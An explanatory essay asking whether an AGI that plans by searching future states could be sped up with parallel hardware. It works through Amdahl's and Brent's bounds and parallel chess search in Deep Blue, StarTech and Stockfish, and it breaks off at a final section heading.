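# Can an AGI that plans by searching future world states be sped up with parallel hardware?

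## The question and the terms it needs

In artificial intelligence, planning means using a model of the world to work out what to do before doing it. A chess program plans by playing out possible continuations in memory and picking the move that leads to the best one. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, might plan in the same way over future states of the world, such as the state of a factory next month or of a negotiation three offers from now. Such a search could be enormous, and the usual way to speed up an enormous computation is to use parallel hardware, which has many processors working at the same time. How much this would speed up the search depends on how much of it can be divided among the processors and how much has to happen in order.

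### Planning as a search through future states

*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from reward), defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions. It defines planning as any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Chess programs do state-space planning, a search through the states that actions lead to. This requires a present state, a set of possible actions, a model that predicts the result of each action, a value for each state reached, and a choice of action.

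A traveller is at home at nine and has a flight at noon. She can drive, call a taxi, or take a bus to the railway station and then a train. She predicts what would follow from each option. For example, the car needs petrol and the airport car park is often full, while the bus should reach the station at 9:40, five minutes before the train leaves. She ranks the outcomes by whether she catches the flight, then by cost, and picks an option. Three people could take one option each and finish in perhaps a third of the time. The bus-and-train option is harder to divide because what happens at the station depends on when the bus arrives. A helper can avoid waiting by working out both cases, train caught and train missed, and discarding one later. This saves time but takes extra work, a trade that parallel search programs often make.

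We can count the steps in a chess position. White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on c4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on a8 and pawns on e5, f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and White has 18 legal moves. A program that looked one move ahead and counted material would choose rook takes e5, which wins a pawn. Three moves later, White is checkmated. Black's rook gives check on a1, White's rook has to return to e1 to block, and Black captures it with checkmate because White's own pawns block the king's escape. Moving the h-pawn one square first would have given the king a way out.

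Suppose each side in a chess game always has 18 possible moves, and a program examines every line four moves deep, counting White's and Black's moves separately. It must value 104,976 final positions. If making a move, valuing a position and comparing two values each count as one step, the whole search takes about 321,000 steps. But each final position is only four moves from the start, and processors can find the best of 18 values in five rounds by comparing them in pairs, a pattern that *Lecture 2 Notes* (Westrick, 2025) calls a reduction. The longest chain of steps that must happen one after another is therefore 25 steps, consisting of four moves, one valuation, and five rounds of comparison at each of four levels. In this example, tree search looks ideal for parallel hardware. Real chess programs are harder to parallelize because they use alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that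 earlier results show cannot change the choice. This shrinks the search, but some parts must then wait for results from others.

### Where opinions divide

In Foresight Institute's *HEPP* (short for human equivalent processing power), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall listed search, including "the tree searches of chess programs", among the parts of AI that run well in parallel. He wrote that "all those processors won't help much" if intelligence is a strongly serial task, but he thought it was not. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, the essayist Gwern writes, "Search usually parallelizes well", referring to search that produces training material for language models. He adds that processors can work with almost no communication if the search splits into sub-trees that do not need to interact and are equally worth exploring.

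The Effective Altruism Forum user hardlyrandom is more doubtful. The user was commenting on the forum's copy of Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists weak points in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. hardlyrandom writes that "the existence of Amdahl's Law implies Moore slowing down is very important" unless one already expects that "easy-to-parallelize approaches will get us to AGI". "Moore" refers to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Under Amdahl's law, the serial part of a fixed task limits how much the task can be sped up. If single chips stop improving, more money mostly buys more chips, and Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from adding them.

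These views conflict less than they first appear. Hall accepts Amdahl's law, and hardlyrandom does not claim that every form of intelligence needs some minimum depth of serial computation. They disagree about what an AGI's software would look like, and neither offers a measurement.

A stronger claim comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that sequential decision problems, which include planning, are inherently serial, meaning that a computer can solve them in reasonable time but, as far as anyone knows, adding a reasonable number of processors cannot make the solution much faster. The paper states two limits on this hypothesis. It concerns the worst cases, so a parallel method may still handle most of the cases that come up in practice. A parallel method may also find an approximate answer that is good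 enough to use. Both limits matter a great deal for planning, because a traveller or a chess player seldom needs the perfect plan.

### Work, span and the limits on speed-up

The work of a parallel computation is the total number of steps across all processors, and its span is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. A single processor takes time equal to the work, and even unlimited processors take time equal to the span. Speed-up is the time on one processor divided by the time on many, so it can never exceed work divided by span, a ratio that Westrick calls the parallelism of the computation. For the chess tree above, this ratio is nearly 13,000.

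Efficiency is the speed-up divided by the number of processors. If doubling the processors always halved the time, efficiency would stay at 100%. Course notes from the University of Washington call this perfect linear speed-up and point out that computers do not achieve it in practice.

The best-known limit goes back to 1967 and to Gene Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. He argued in words, from the machines of his day. About 40% of the instructions in production runs went on housekeeping, the management of data, and this seemed to be sequential. A specialised machine might halve that share, though it would hardly cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would therefore hold any parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. Later writers put the argument as a formula. Let a task take one unit of time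 on one processor, and let *s* be the share of that time that goes on serial steps. With *p* processors the serial steps still take *s*, while the rest shrinks to (1 − *s*)/*p*, so that

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*p*)

With a serial share of 5% and 1,000 processors, the denominator is 0.05 + 0.00095 and the speed-up is 19.6. Efficiency is just under 2%. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/0.05, or 20, however many processors are used. The first 20 processors give a speed-up of about 10, and the other 980 do not quite double it.

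John Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied that hardly anyone outside academic research runs a fixed task on ever larger machines, because people use larger machines to solve larger problems. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations (stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow) on 1,024 processors. The serial shares were between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 by letting the simulations grow with the machine and comparing the run time with the time one processor would have needed for the enlarged problem. This scaled speed-up is *s′* + (1 − *s′*)*p*, where *s′* is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. With a serial share of 5% and 1,000 processors, it is 950.

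Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the two laws are identical, so the figures 19.6 and 950 do not conflict. The arithmetic supports this. A job that spends 5% of its time on serial steps on 1,000 processors would spend only about 0.005% of its time on them on one processor, and with that figure Amdahl's formula also gives 950. Gustafson's reply therefore shows that a large machine can stay busy on a large problem, but it does not change how fast the original fixed task can run.

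*Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) warns against confusing more work with a bigger problem, since in many scientific algorithms the work grows faster than the problem does. If work grows with the cube of the problem's size, a thousand times the work handles a problem only ten times as large. In an unpruned search tree, the work grows even faster. With 18 possible moves at every turn, each extra move of depth multiplies the work by 18, so a thousand times the work deepens the search by only two to three moves.

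Amdahl's formula treats a program as one serial block and one perfectly divisible block, which is a crude picture of a search whose branches start and stop at different times. Brent's bound, which Pollett (2015), in *More Multithreaded algorithms*, dates to 1974, needs only the work and the span:

time ≤ work/*p* + span

The bound holds for any scheduler that never leaves a processor idle while a step is ready to run. Every processor can be busy for at most work/*p* clock ticks, because after that no work remains. In a tick when some processors are idle, every ready step is running, so the longest remaining chain gets one step shorter. The number of such ticks therefore can't exceed the span.

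Suppose a search takes 1,000,000 steps of work and has a span of 10,000. With 100 processors the bound is 10,000 + 10,000, so the search needs at most 20,000 steps and runs at least 50 times as fast as on one processor. With 1,000 processors it needs at most 11,000 steps, a speed-up of about 91. No number of processors can bring it below 10,000 steps, so the speed-up can never exceed 100. The bound leaves out the overhead of sharing memory and moving data, which can be considerable. Amdahl estimated that two processors with a shared memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver about 1.8 times the performance.

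### Sooner, bigger or better

The claim that search "parallelises well" can mean that the same search finishes sooner, that a bigger search fits in the same time, or that the bigger search leads to better decisions. Showing one of these does not establish the others.

Chess programmers distinguish the first two. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, they typically use "speedup" for the change in the time needed to reach a given depth, and "scaling" for the change in the number of positions examined per second. A program can scale well but speed up poorly if a serial search would have skipped many of the extra positions. The time to finish a given search would matter most for an AGI that had to react to events, but an AGI with a week to plan might gain more from a bigger search.

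Decision quality has to be measured separately from search speed. In *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Chaslot, Winands and van den Herik (2008) tested several ways of running their Go program Mango on up to 16 threads (a thread is one sequence of instructions that a processor runs). In the simplest, all 16 threads played out simulated games from the same position. Mango completed 7.6 times as many simulated games per second as it did on one thread, but it played only as well as a single-threaded Mango given 2.4 times the thinking time.

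Searching more usually leads to better decisions, but not always, even for a serial machine with unlimited time. In a maze of 47 positions described in *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a program that did no planning took about 25 attempts to find a near-optimal route. With five planning steps for each real step it took about five attempts, and with fifty it took about three. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) reviews games in which a deeper search leads to worse moves. Researchers in the 1980s found this effect in artificial games built for the purpose. Dana Nau and colleagues later concluded that it is strongest where each turn offers many moves, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the scoring function has few distinct scores. The effect is not widespread in real games, although it can occur in some sub-games of chess.

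A wrong model is probably the more serious problem outside board games, where the program is not given the rules. Sutton and Barto describe a second maze in which a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps while the old, longer route stays open. Two of the three programs they tested never switched to the shortcut. Their models did not contain it, so more planning only made them less likely to step that way and find it. The third program found it because it received a bonus for trying actions it had not tried for a long time, and trying them corrected its model.

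## Deep Blue: alpha-beta search on hundreds of chips

A chess program doesn't face the problem of a wrong model, because the rules fix exactly which position follows from each move. Chess can therefore show how well search alone divides among processors. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, spread its search over 480 special-purpose chips. However, it gained far more from pruning than from the number of its chips, and pruning makes a search hard to divide.

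### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Chess programs choose moves by minimax. They score each final position from White's point of view, then work backwards, assuming that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest. In the small tree below, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
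|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, 7, 9 | 2 |
| C | 6, 4, 7 | 4 |

Minimax values all nine final positions and picks C. Alpha-beta pruning makes the same choice after valuing seven. Once the program has valued the replies to A, White is sure of at least 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so Black can hold White to 2 or less there. White will not play B whatever the other two replies score, so the program skips them. It still has to value all three replies to C, since none of them scores 3 or less.

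Suppose each of White's moves now gets its own processor. The processor working on B starts before A has a value, so it can't stop after the first reply and has to value all three. The search takes three steps instead of seven, a speed-up of 2.3 on three processors. B's processor could instead wait for the value of A and then value only one reply. This avoids two wasted valuations, but the search takes four steps. Every parallel version of alpha-beta involves this choice between doing work that may turn out to be useless and waiting to find out whether it is needed.

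The order in which the program searches moves also affects how many positions it must value. If it had started with C and always tried Black's strongest reply first, it would have valued only five positions, three after C and one each after A and B. Programs therefore try to guess the best move before they search. *Speculative Parallelism & Leiserchess* (Leiserson, 2018) describes the usual method, which is to search one move deep, then two, then three, using the best moves from each round to order the next. The early rounds add little work because each is much smaller than the one after it.

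### How much pruning saves

Chess programmers call a move by one player a ply. If every position offers *b* moves and the search goes *d* plies deep, an exhaustive search values *b*^*d* final positions, which are the leaves of the tree. With the best move first everywhere, alpha-beta values only

*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1

leaves, where the brackets round *d*/2 up and down. Programmers usually credit this count to Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, although Marsland and Campbell (1982), in *Parallel Search of Strongly Ordered Game Trees*, cite a publication of 1969 for it.

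The formula adds up the leaves needed for two proofs. To show that White can get at least a certain score, the program needs only one good move at each of White's turns but must check every reply by Black, which takes *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ leaves. To show that White cannot get more, it must check every move by White but needs only one good reply to each, which takes *b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ leaves. The line in which both sides play their best moves appears in both proofs, so the formula subtracts one. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, gives the example of a move that leaves the queen open to capture. The program can reject the move because of that capture alone, but it must first check all of its own answers to the capture.

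A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. At six plies, exhaustive search visits 1,838,265,625 leaves and perfectly ordered alpha-beta visits 85,749. Exhaustive search divides almost perfectly among processors, but it would need about 21,000 of them to match one processor running alpha-beta. At eight plies it would need about 750,000.

No real program orders its moves perfectly. Marsland and Campbell defined a "strongly ordered" tree as one in which the first move tried is the best 70% of the time and the best move is among the first quarter 90% of the time, which they considered realistic for chess programs. They then simulated searches of small artificial trees. At a depth of four plies, the average numbers of leaves were:

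| Moves per position | Perfect order | Strong order | Random order | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 127 | 281 | 690 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 511 | 1,286 | 4,125 | 65,536 |
| 24 | 1,151 | 2,946 | 10,425 | 331,776 |

With 24 moves per position, a search with strong move ordering examines about 2.6 times the ideal number of leaves, while an exhaustive search examines 288 times the ideal. Real parallel programs also prune, so they fall between these extremes. They lose some of the cut-offs that a serial search would find, and designers try to keep that loss small.

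### Search overhead, waiting and communication

A parallel alpha-beta search loses time in three ways. Search overhead is the extra work a processor does when it lacks a result that would have let it skip a branch, as happened with move B. Waiting is the time processors spend idle while another processor finishes a search that the next step depends on. Communication is the time spent passing positions, scores and stop signals between processors.

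Communication also includes the time processors spend sharing memory. The same chess position can arise from different orders of moves, so programs store the positions they have searched, with the results, in a transposition table. Marsland and Campbell report that this table typically makes searches at least five times as fast in some endgames and improves performance by 25% to 50% in the middle of the game. A parallel program wants all its processors to use one table, but they may then delay one another. One programmer moved his chess engine from a four-core computer to a 24-core server and found that it ran slower with more than five cores than with five, because the processors were waiting for access to the same memory. After he changed the code, the engine kept gaining speed up to 20 cores.

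A simple formula combines the losses. If *p* processors together do *w* times the work of the best serial program, and spend a share *u* of their time searching, then

speed-up = *p* × *u* / *w*

If a hundred processors spend 60% of their time searching and together do twice the work of a serial search, the speed-up is 30. Scaling, the gain in positions searched per second, depends only on the number of processors and the fraction of time they spend searching (*p* × *u*), so it doesn't account for the extra work.

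### Searching the first move before dividing the rest

The standard remedy for search overhead is the Young Brothers Wait Concept, which the Chess Programming Wiki traces to Rainer Feldmann and colleagues in 1991. At each position, the program searches the first move before it lets other processors start on the rest. If the first move cuts off the search, the program can skip the others. Otherwise, it assumes that it will need to search them all and divides them among the processors. Leiserson explains that in a perfectly ordered tree, the program examines either one move or every move at each position, so if the first move doesn't cut off the search, the rest are needed.

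Waiting for the first move lengthens the chain of steps that must happen in order, but most of the work can still be done in parallel. In the six-ply tree with 35 moves and perfect ordering, the program first values the leaf at the end of the best line. It then works back up that line, searching all the alternatives at each position together as a batch. Counting only leaf valuations, the longest chains in the six batches are 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4. With the first leaf, this makes 15 valuations in a row out of a total of 85,749, so about 5,700 processors could in principle do useful work. At 12 plies the chain is 127 valuations out of 3.7 billion, which leaves room for about 29 million processors. Each further two plies multiply the work by 35 but only roughly double the chain. Alpha-beta therefore allows far more parallel work than a long chain of arithmetic does, at least when the moves are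 in the right order.

Parallel search wastes work when the moves are in the wrong order. Suppose the first move fails to cut off the search and the second would have succeeded. A serial program stops after the second move, but a parallel program has already started on the third, fourth and fifth and has to abandon them. Leiserson says in his lecture that parallel alpha-beta "will always waste some work" in practice. His rule of thumb is to start speculative work, meaning work that a serial program might never do, only when there is little other work to share out and a good chance that the program will need the result.

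Jamboree search, a variant of the same idea, reduces the amount of wasted computation. After fully searching the first move, it tests in parallel whether each of the others is better than the best one so far, which takes less work than finding an exact score. If a move passes the test, the program waits for the moves before it to finish and then searches that move in full. Full searches of competing moves therefore run one after another, which saves work but lengthens the chain of dependent steps.

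### How Deep Blue divided its search

Deep Blue ran on an IBM RS/6000 SP supercomputer with 30 nodes, each a workstation-class computer that controlled 16 chess chips. Hsu, who designed the chips, describes how the machine ran a 12-ply search. One node acted as master and searched the first four plies in software. This produced about a thousand positions, which all 30 nodes then searched for another four plies, multiplying the number by about a thousand again. The chips searched the last four plies and ran a quiescence search, which follows captures and other forcing moves until the position is calm enough to score.

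The factor of a thousand shows how much the machine was pruning. With 35 moves per position, four plies would multiply the number of positions by 1.5 million without pruning, and by about 35², or 1,225, with perfect pruning.

The software handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the search depth. This division let the nodes run complicated rules for extending the search along forcing lines, sometimes to about 40 plies, while the chips did a simple search very quickly. A node could start a search on one chip and do other work while that search ran, so the node did not have to exchange messages about every position.

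Each chip also worked in parallel internally. Its move generator was an array of 64 cells, one for each square of the board, that computed all possible captures at once. A serial program would waste time computing moves it might never use, but the chip's extra circuits ran simultaneously and added no time. A chip needed about ten clock cycles per position and searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. Hsu estimates that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to process one position. This kind of parallelism causes no search overhead, because it speeds up work on positions the program has already decided to examine.

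At full speed, Deep Blue's 480 chips could have searched about a billion positions per second. Hsu puts the sustained speed at 200 million, about a fifth of their capacity. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002) reports speeds close to 200 million in quiet positions and about 100 million in tactical ones, where long sequences of forcing moves are available. The average over the longer searches of the 1997 match was 126 million.

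These figures include wasted positions, so efficiency has to be measured separately. The same paper compares a single node carrying 24 chips with a single chip. The 24 chips were about 18 times as fast in quiet positions, an efficiency of 75%, but only about 7 times as fast in tactical positions, or 30%. This is probably because forcing lines make a few branches of the tree much deeper than the rest, so most of the chips run out of work while a few are still busy.

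The evidence for the full machine was only indirect. It suggested an efficiency of about 12% in quiet positions and 8% in tactical ones, which with 480 chips means speed-ups of roughly 58 and 38. By these estimates, the full machine was between three and six times as fast as a 24-chip version, with twenty times as many chips.

Hsu writes that more work on the software could have made the system two to four times as fast, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead. They did so because of their 1996 match against Kasparov. An earlier Deep Blue was level with him after four games, but by then he had found its weaknesses, and he won the last two easily. For 1997 the team put more chess knowledge into the chips and made that knowledge adjustable between games. Deep Blue won the 1997 match by 3.5 to 2.5, though six games are too few to separate the effect of knowledge from the effect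 of speed.

Hsu also remarks that a buyer with enough money could have built a machine more than a hundred times faster than Deep Blue without faster chips, because at least one RS/6000 SP had over 4,000 processors. This is true of the chips' combined peak speed in positions per second. It is much less convincing as a forecast of actual search speed, given how far efficiency fell between 24 chips and 480.

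Pruning mattered far more than the number of chips. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions for each move. Well-ordered alpha-beta examines roughly the square root of the number of positions in the full tree, so Hsu calculates that pruning made the search up to 40 billion times as fast as searching the full tree. The 480 chips could make the search at most 480 times as fast as one chip could.

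### StarTech and *Socrates

Deep Blue's designers treated parallel efficiency as one engineering problem among many. In the same years, researchers building chess programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured what limited parallel efficiency. Their program StarTech (Kuszmaul, 1995) used Jamboree search on a 512-processor Connection Machine CM-5 supercomputer and tied for third place at the 1993 ACM International Computer Chess Championship. Its processors shared one transposition table, and idle processors took work from busy ones.

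Kuszmaul measured the program's work and its critical path, which is another name for span. StarTech did two to three times as much work as the best serial version. Under tournament conditions its critical path was less than 0.1% of the work, so on average more than 1,000 processors could have been busy at once. The running time came close to

*T* ≈ 1.02 × *W*/*P* + 1.5 × *C*

where *W* is the work, *P* the number of processors and *C* the critical path. This has the same form as Brent's bound, with slightly larger multipliers for the costs of a real machine.

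By this formula, if the critical path is exactly 0.1% of the work, 512 processors run StarTech about 290 times as fast as one processor would. But one processor running StarTech would take two to three times as long as the best serial program, so the speed-up over that program is only about 95 to 145, an efficiency of 19% to 28%. Doubling the processors to 1,024 would make StarTech only about 1.4 times as fast, because the critical path would then account for more than half of the running time. A deeper search could use more processors before the critical path limited the speed-up this much.

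Cilk, a programming system based on C, continued this style of measurement by reporting the work and critical path of any program written in it. Joerg (1996), in *The Cilk System for Parallel Multithreaded Computing*, calls the chess program *Socrates the most complex application anyone had written in Cilk. The program came second in the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, running on a 1,824-node Intel Paragon.

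Knowing both the work and the critical path matters when programmers develop on a small machine and compete on a large one. Suppose one version of a program needs 3,000 seconds of work and has a critical path of one second, while a second version needs half the work but has a critical path of six seconds. Running time can be estimated as the work divided by the number of processors, plus the critical path. On 32 processors, the first version takes about 95 seconds and the second takes 53. On 1,824 processors, the first takes 2.6 seconds and the second takes 6.8. A programmer who timed both versions only on the small machine would choose the one that is slower on the large machine.

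### Why published speed-ups differ

Chess programmers have long argued over why research papers report such large speed-ups. The owner of the 24-core server mentioned above used Young Brothers Wait and reached a speed-up of 4.1 with eight threads, 6.3 with 16 and 6.8 with 20. His efficiency at 16 threads was about 40%. The research literature on the same method, as he understood it, reported a speed-up of about 300 on 1,000 processors, an efficiency of 30%. He asked whether those results came from completely different conditions or his program had a fault.

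His program was part of the answer. Crafty, another chess engine that used Young Brothers Wait, reached a speed-up of 15.3 on 20 cores. Its developer had removed almost all the locks, which make one thread wait while another uses the same data, and had made threads split the search near the top of the tree, where each piece of work is large. Crafty searched 16.3 times as many positions per second as on one core, so nearly all the extra positions were useful. The slower engine searched 6.5 times as many positions per second with eight threads as with one but finished only 4.1 times as fast, so it examined about 60% more positions than it would have on one thread.

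The tests also differed. The slower engine searched its test positions to 11 plies, while Crafty searched to depths that took 20 cores several minutes per position. Deeper trees have more work to share for each step on the critical path, and the slower engine also did somewhat better in deeper searches. The choice of positions affects the result too, as Deep Blue's figures for quiet and tactical positions show, and Crafty's test used 24 positions from a single game.

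The choice of serial program for comparison can matter more than any of this. Hopp and Sanders, in *Parallel Game Tree Search On SIMD Machines*, report speed-ups of up to 5,850 on a machine with about 16,000 processors, more than ten times the largest they knew of. They say this requires large enough trees and a program that doesn't use strong methods for ordering moves. Without good ordering, the search prunes less, which leaves more work to divide among processors and makes the parallel version look better. In Marsland and Campbell's simulations with 24 moves per position, a randomly ordered search visited 3.5 times as many leaves as a strongly ordered one. If the same ratio applied here, a speed-up of 5,850 over the weaker program would be about 1,650 over the stronger one, and the ratio grows with depth. Such a result shows that the hardware can be kept busy, but a player who wants the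 best move soonest needs a comparison with the best serial program.

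## Stockfish: many threads sharing one memory

Deep Blue and StarTech divided the tree carefully, to keep processors away from branches that a serial program would have skipped. Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers write for ordinary computers, gave up most of these precautions in version 7, released in January 2016. All its threads search the same position at the same time, with very little coordination, and share results through a table in shared memory. This looks like a poor use of many processors when measured by how soon the program reaches a given depth, but much better when measured by how well it plays.

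### The transposition table

A transposition table saves a program from searching the same position twice when different orders of moves lead to it. Each entry holds a fingerprint of the position, the depth of the search below it, the best move found, and either a score or, if alpha-beta cut the search short, a limit on the score.

When the program reaches a stored position again, it checks whether the earlier search went deep enough. If so, it takes the stored score and skips the branch. If not, it still tries the stored move first, which improves its move ordering.

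The table has a fixed size, so new entries eventually overwrite old ones. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish team, reports the effect of table size on playing strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. In games with four minutes per side plus 2.4 seconds per move, shrinking the table from 256 megabytes to 64 made no measurable difference, but shrinking it to one megabyte lowered Stockfish's rating by 95 Elo. More threads fill the table faster. The Stockfish FAQ suggests 64 megabytes for a one-minute game on one thread and 512 for the same game on eight.

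### How Lazy SMP works

The method is called Lazy SMP. SMP stands for symmetric multiprocessing, in which several processors share one memory. Peter Osterlund, who wrote the chess engine Texel, describes his version in *Lazy SMP and "lazy cluster" experiments*. One master thread searches the position as a serial program would, and it starts all the helper threads searching that position too. Half the helpers search to the same depth as the master and half go one ply deeper. Every thread writes its results into the shared table and reads what the others have written. If a helper finishes first, the master stops its own search and uses the helper's result.

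The threads search different branches without being assigned them, because they started at different depths and run at slightly different speeds. When one thread reaches a position that another has already finished, it reads the result from the table. Sometimes two threads search the same position before either has stored a result, and one of those searches is wasted. But no thread ever waits for another, and the threads use the table without locks. On 32 cores, Texel examined about 31 times as many positions per second as on one.

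Stockfish's threads now share somewhat more than this. Chess engines record which moves worked well earlier in the search. In 2016 the developers gave each thread its own copy of one such record because threads were competing for access to the shared one, according to NCM's *Dev Builds » 20160916-0615* (2016), a page on a site that tests new versions of Stockfish. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025) shows that in December 2025 they let the threads share a different record, which holds corrections to the engine's evaluations. This helped overall but slowed the program down on machines with many threads. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260110-1446* (2026) describes the fix, which took account of which processor cores share a cache, the small fast memory close to the cores.

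People on the TalkChess forum, where many engine authors write, have given two reasons for the switch to Lazy SMP, which are better results on big machines and simplicity. Kai Laskos recalled that the old Stockfish beat its rival Komodo on one core but lost badly to it on 16 to 32 cores in the Top Chess Engine Championship, and that Stockfish started winning there too after it changed methods. Corbit later wrote in *Lazy SMP and "lazy cluster" experiments* that Lazy SMP "works pretty well and it is easy to get right". The old method was hard to get right. In September 2015 a user with a 20-core machine found that Stockfish occasionally froze, and NCM's *Dev Builds » 20150910-1815* (2015) traces the fault to a thread that the program had wrongly marked as helping with a shared branch.

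Corbit guessed that the switch itself gained fewer than 10 Elo, which fits badly with Laskos's account. Better coordination between threads can still help a little. In the same discussion, Osterlund reported tests of ABDADA, a scheme in which threads also mark the positions they are working on so that others can start elsewhere. It beat his Lazy SMP by 8 to 18 Elo on 2 to 40 cores.

### Time to depth and playing strength

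Carl Bicknell timed a 2016 version of Stockfish on a 24-core machine. One thread took about 36 minutes to reach depth 34 from the starting position. With 24 threads, the program examined about 23 times as many positions per second, but Bicknell estimated in *Time to depth concerns* that it reached that depth only three to four times as fast. Ten runs with 24 threads took from under six minutes to more than 17 minutes. Crafty, which used Young Brothers Wait, had reached a speed-up of 15.3 on 20 cores.

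A test of several engines on 150 positions showed the same pattern. With eight threads, a version of Stockfish that still used Young Brothers Wait reached a set depth 4.8 times as fast as with one thread. Houdini, which used the same method, was 4.1 times as fast. Cheng and Andscacs, which used Lazy SMP, were only 2.4 and 1.5 times as fast.

Depth 34 doesn't mean the same thing on one thread as on 24, so these figures are less damning than they look. When Cheng played against itself with both sides stopping at the same depth, the side with eight threads won by 66 Elo. The usual explanation is that the extra threads make the search wider. They fill the table with results for lines that a single thread would have pruned or examined only briefly, so the program has more information to use when it reaches a given depth.

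Replying to Bicknell, Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, dismissed the widening as an accidental side effect of a search with too much overhead. He pointed out that a program can search more widely without any parallelism if that is worth doing. His objection is fair, because if a wider search plays better, the right comparison is with a serial program that also searches more widely. But Stockfish's developers constantly test changes to its pruning, and they would probably have noticed an easy gain of this kind in the single-threaded program.

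Hyatt preferred to measure time to depth partly because measuring playing strength takes an enormous number of games. In *Stockfish 8*, the tester fastgm measured strength by matching one thread against two threads with half the time, and then against four threads with a quarter of the time, for 3,000 games each. If extra threads were as good as extra time, both matches would have been level. One thread won the first by 6 Elo and the second by 18. In the second match, the four threads reached an average depth of 26.3 plies, compared with 28.6 for the single thread, so they played nearly as well while searching more than two plies less deeply.

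### Doubling the threads and doubling the time

Extra threads may gain little because they duplicate work, or because more search of any kind would gain little. Matches like these separate the two causes, while a test that only adds cores mixes them together. Only the second cause limits the gain from extra time on one thread, so the gap between that gain and the gain from extra threads shows how much is lost by running the search in parallel.

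Laskos converted fastgm's results into speed-ups by taking a doubling of thinking time to add about 90 Elo. Two threads fell 6 Elo short of that, or about 0.067 of a doubling, so they were equivalent to a processor 2^0.933, or 1.91, times as fast. For four threads he got 3.52. The 90 Elo figure came from matches of Komodo against itself, so he was assuming that Stockfish gains about as much from a doubling.

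*Useful data* reports an older test with eight threads, in games of one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. Eight threads gained 179 Elo over one thread, and giving one thread eight times as long gained 218. The page divides the first gain by the second and calls the result, 82%, the efficiency. However, this is a ratio of Elo gains, and Elo rises with the number of doublings in time. If three doublings gain 218 Elo, then 179 Elo corresponds to about 2.5 doublings, or a speed-up of about 5.5. Dividing that speed-up by the eight threads gives an efficiency, in the usual sense, of 69%.

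In a later test on the same page, which counted positions instead of seconds, Stockfish had to examine about twice as many positions with 64 threads as with one to play equally well.

| Threads | Budget for the threaded side | Speed-up in playing strength | Efficiency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 minutes + 1.5 seconds per move | 1.91 | 96% | fastgm |
| 4 | 75 seconds + 0.75 seconds per move | 3.52 | 88% | fastgm |
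| 8 | 60 seconds + 0.6 seconds per move | about 5.5 | 69% | *Useful data* |
| 64 | about twice the single thread's budget of 240 million positions + 2.4 million per move | about 32 | 50% | *Useful data* |

The last row assumes that 64 threads really do examine 64 times as many positions per second, which depends on the machine.

One forum member noticed that the figures for two and four threads fit Amdahl's law exactly with a serial share of 4.5%. The speed-up would then be 13.4 on 32 threads, about 17 on 64, and never more than 22. The later result, a speed-up of about 32 on 64 threads, is almost twice that prediction. Lazy SMP has no fixed serial block of the sort Amdahl's law describes. It loses efficiency mainly by searching extra positions, and the share of these falls as the search gets longer. The Stockfish team extrapolated this trend to the long games of engine championships and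 estimated an efficiency of 80% or more on over 300 threads, though they call the extrapolation "a leap of faith".

The other loss was that extra computing added much less strength in longer games. In games of ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, eight times the thinking time added about 393 Elo, or 131 per doubling. In the one-minute games it added 218, or 73 per doubling. Using more threads instead of more time lost 17% of the gain in the short games and 18% in the longer ones, so game length hardly changed how well threads substituted for time.

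The gains have shrunk further since. A test from March 2026 ran Stockfish 18 in very fast games on a machine with two AMD Epyc 7B12 processors, and rated it at 3,814 on one core, 3,826 on two and 3,836 on four. With four cores, it examined about four times as many positions per second as with one and gained 22 Elo. In 2022 the same tester had found a gain of about 40 Elo. The threads don't seem to be the cause. Andrew Grant, a developer of the engine Torch, reported in *6 cores vs 1 core surprised me* (2024) that doubling the cores was almost as good as doubling the time in games with one second per move.

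Part of the shrinkage comes from the rating scale. About 92% of the games in the 2026 test were draws, and two players who nearly always draw end up with nearly equal ratings even if one is clearly better. In *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo in one-minute games from deliberately unbalanced openings, but by only 72 from ordinary ones. Elo per doubling therefore partly reflects chess itself, where good play by both sides usually leads to a draw. A planner in a domain without draws might keep gaining for longer.

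### Why each doubling buys so little depth

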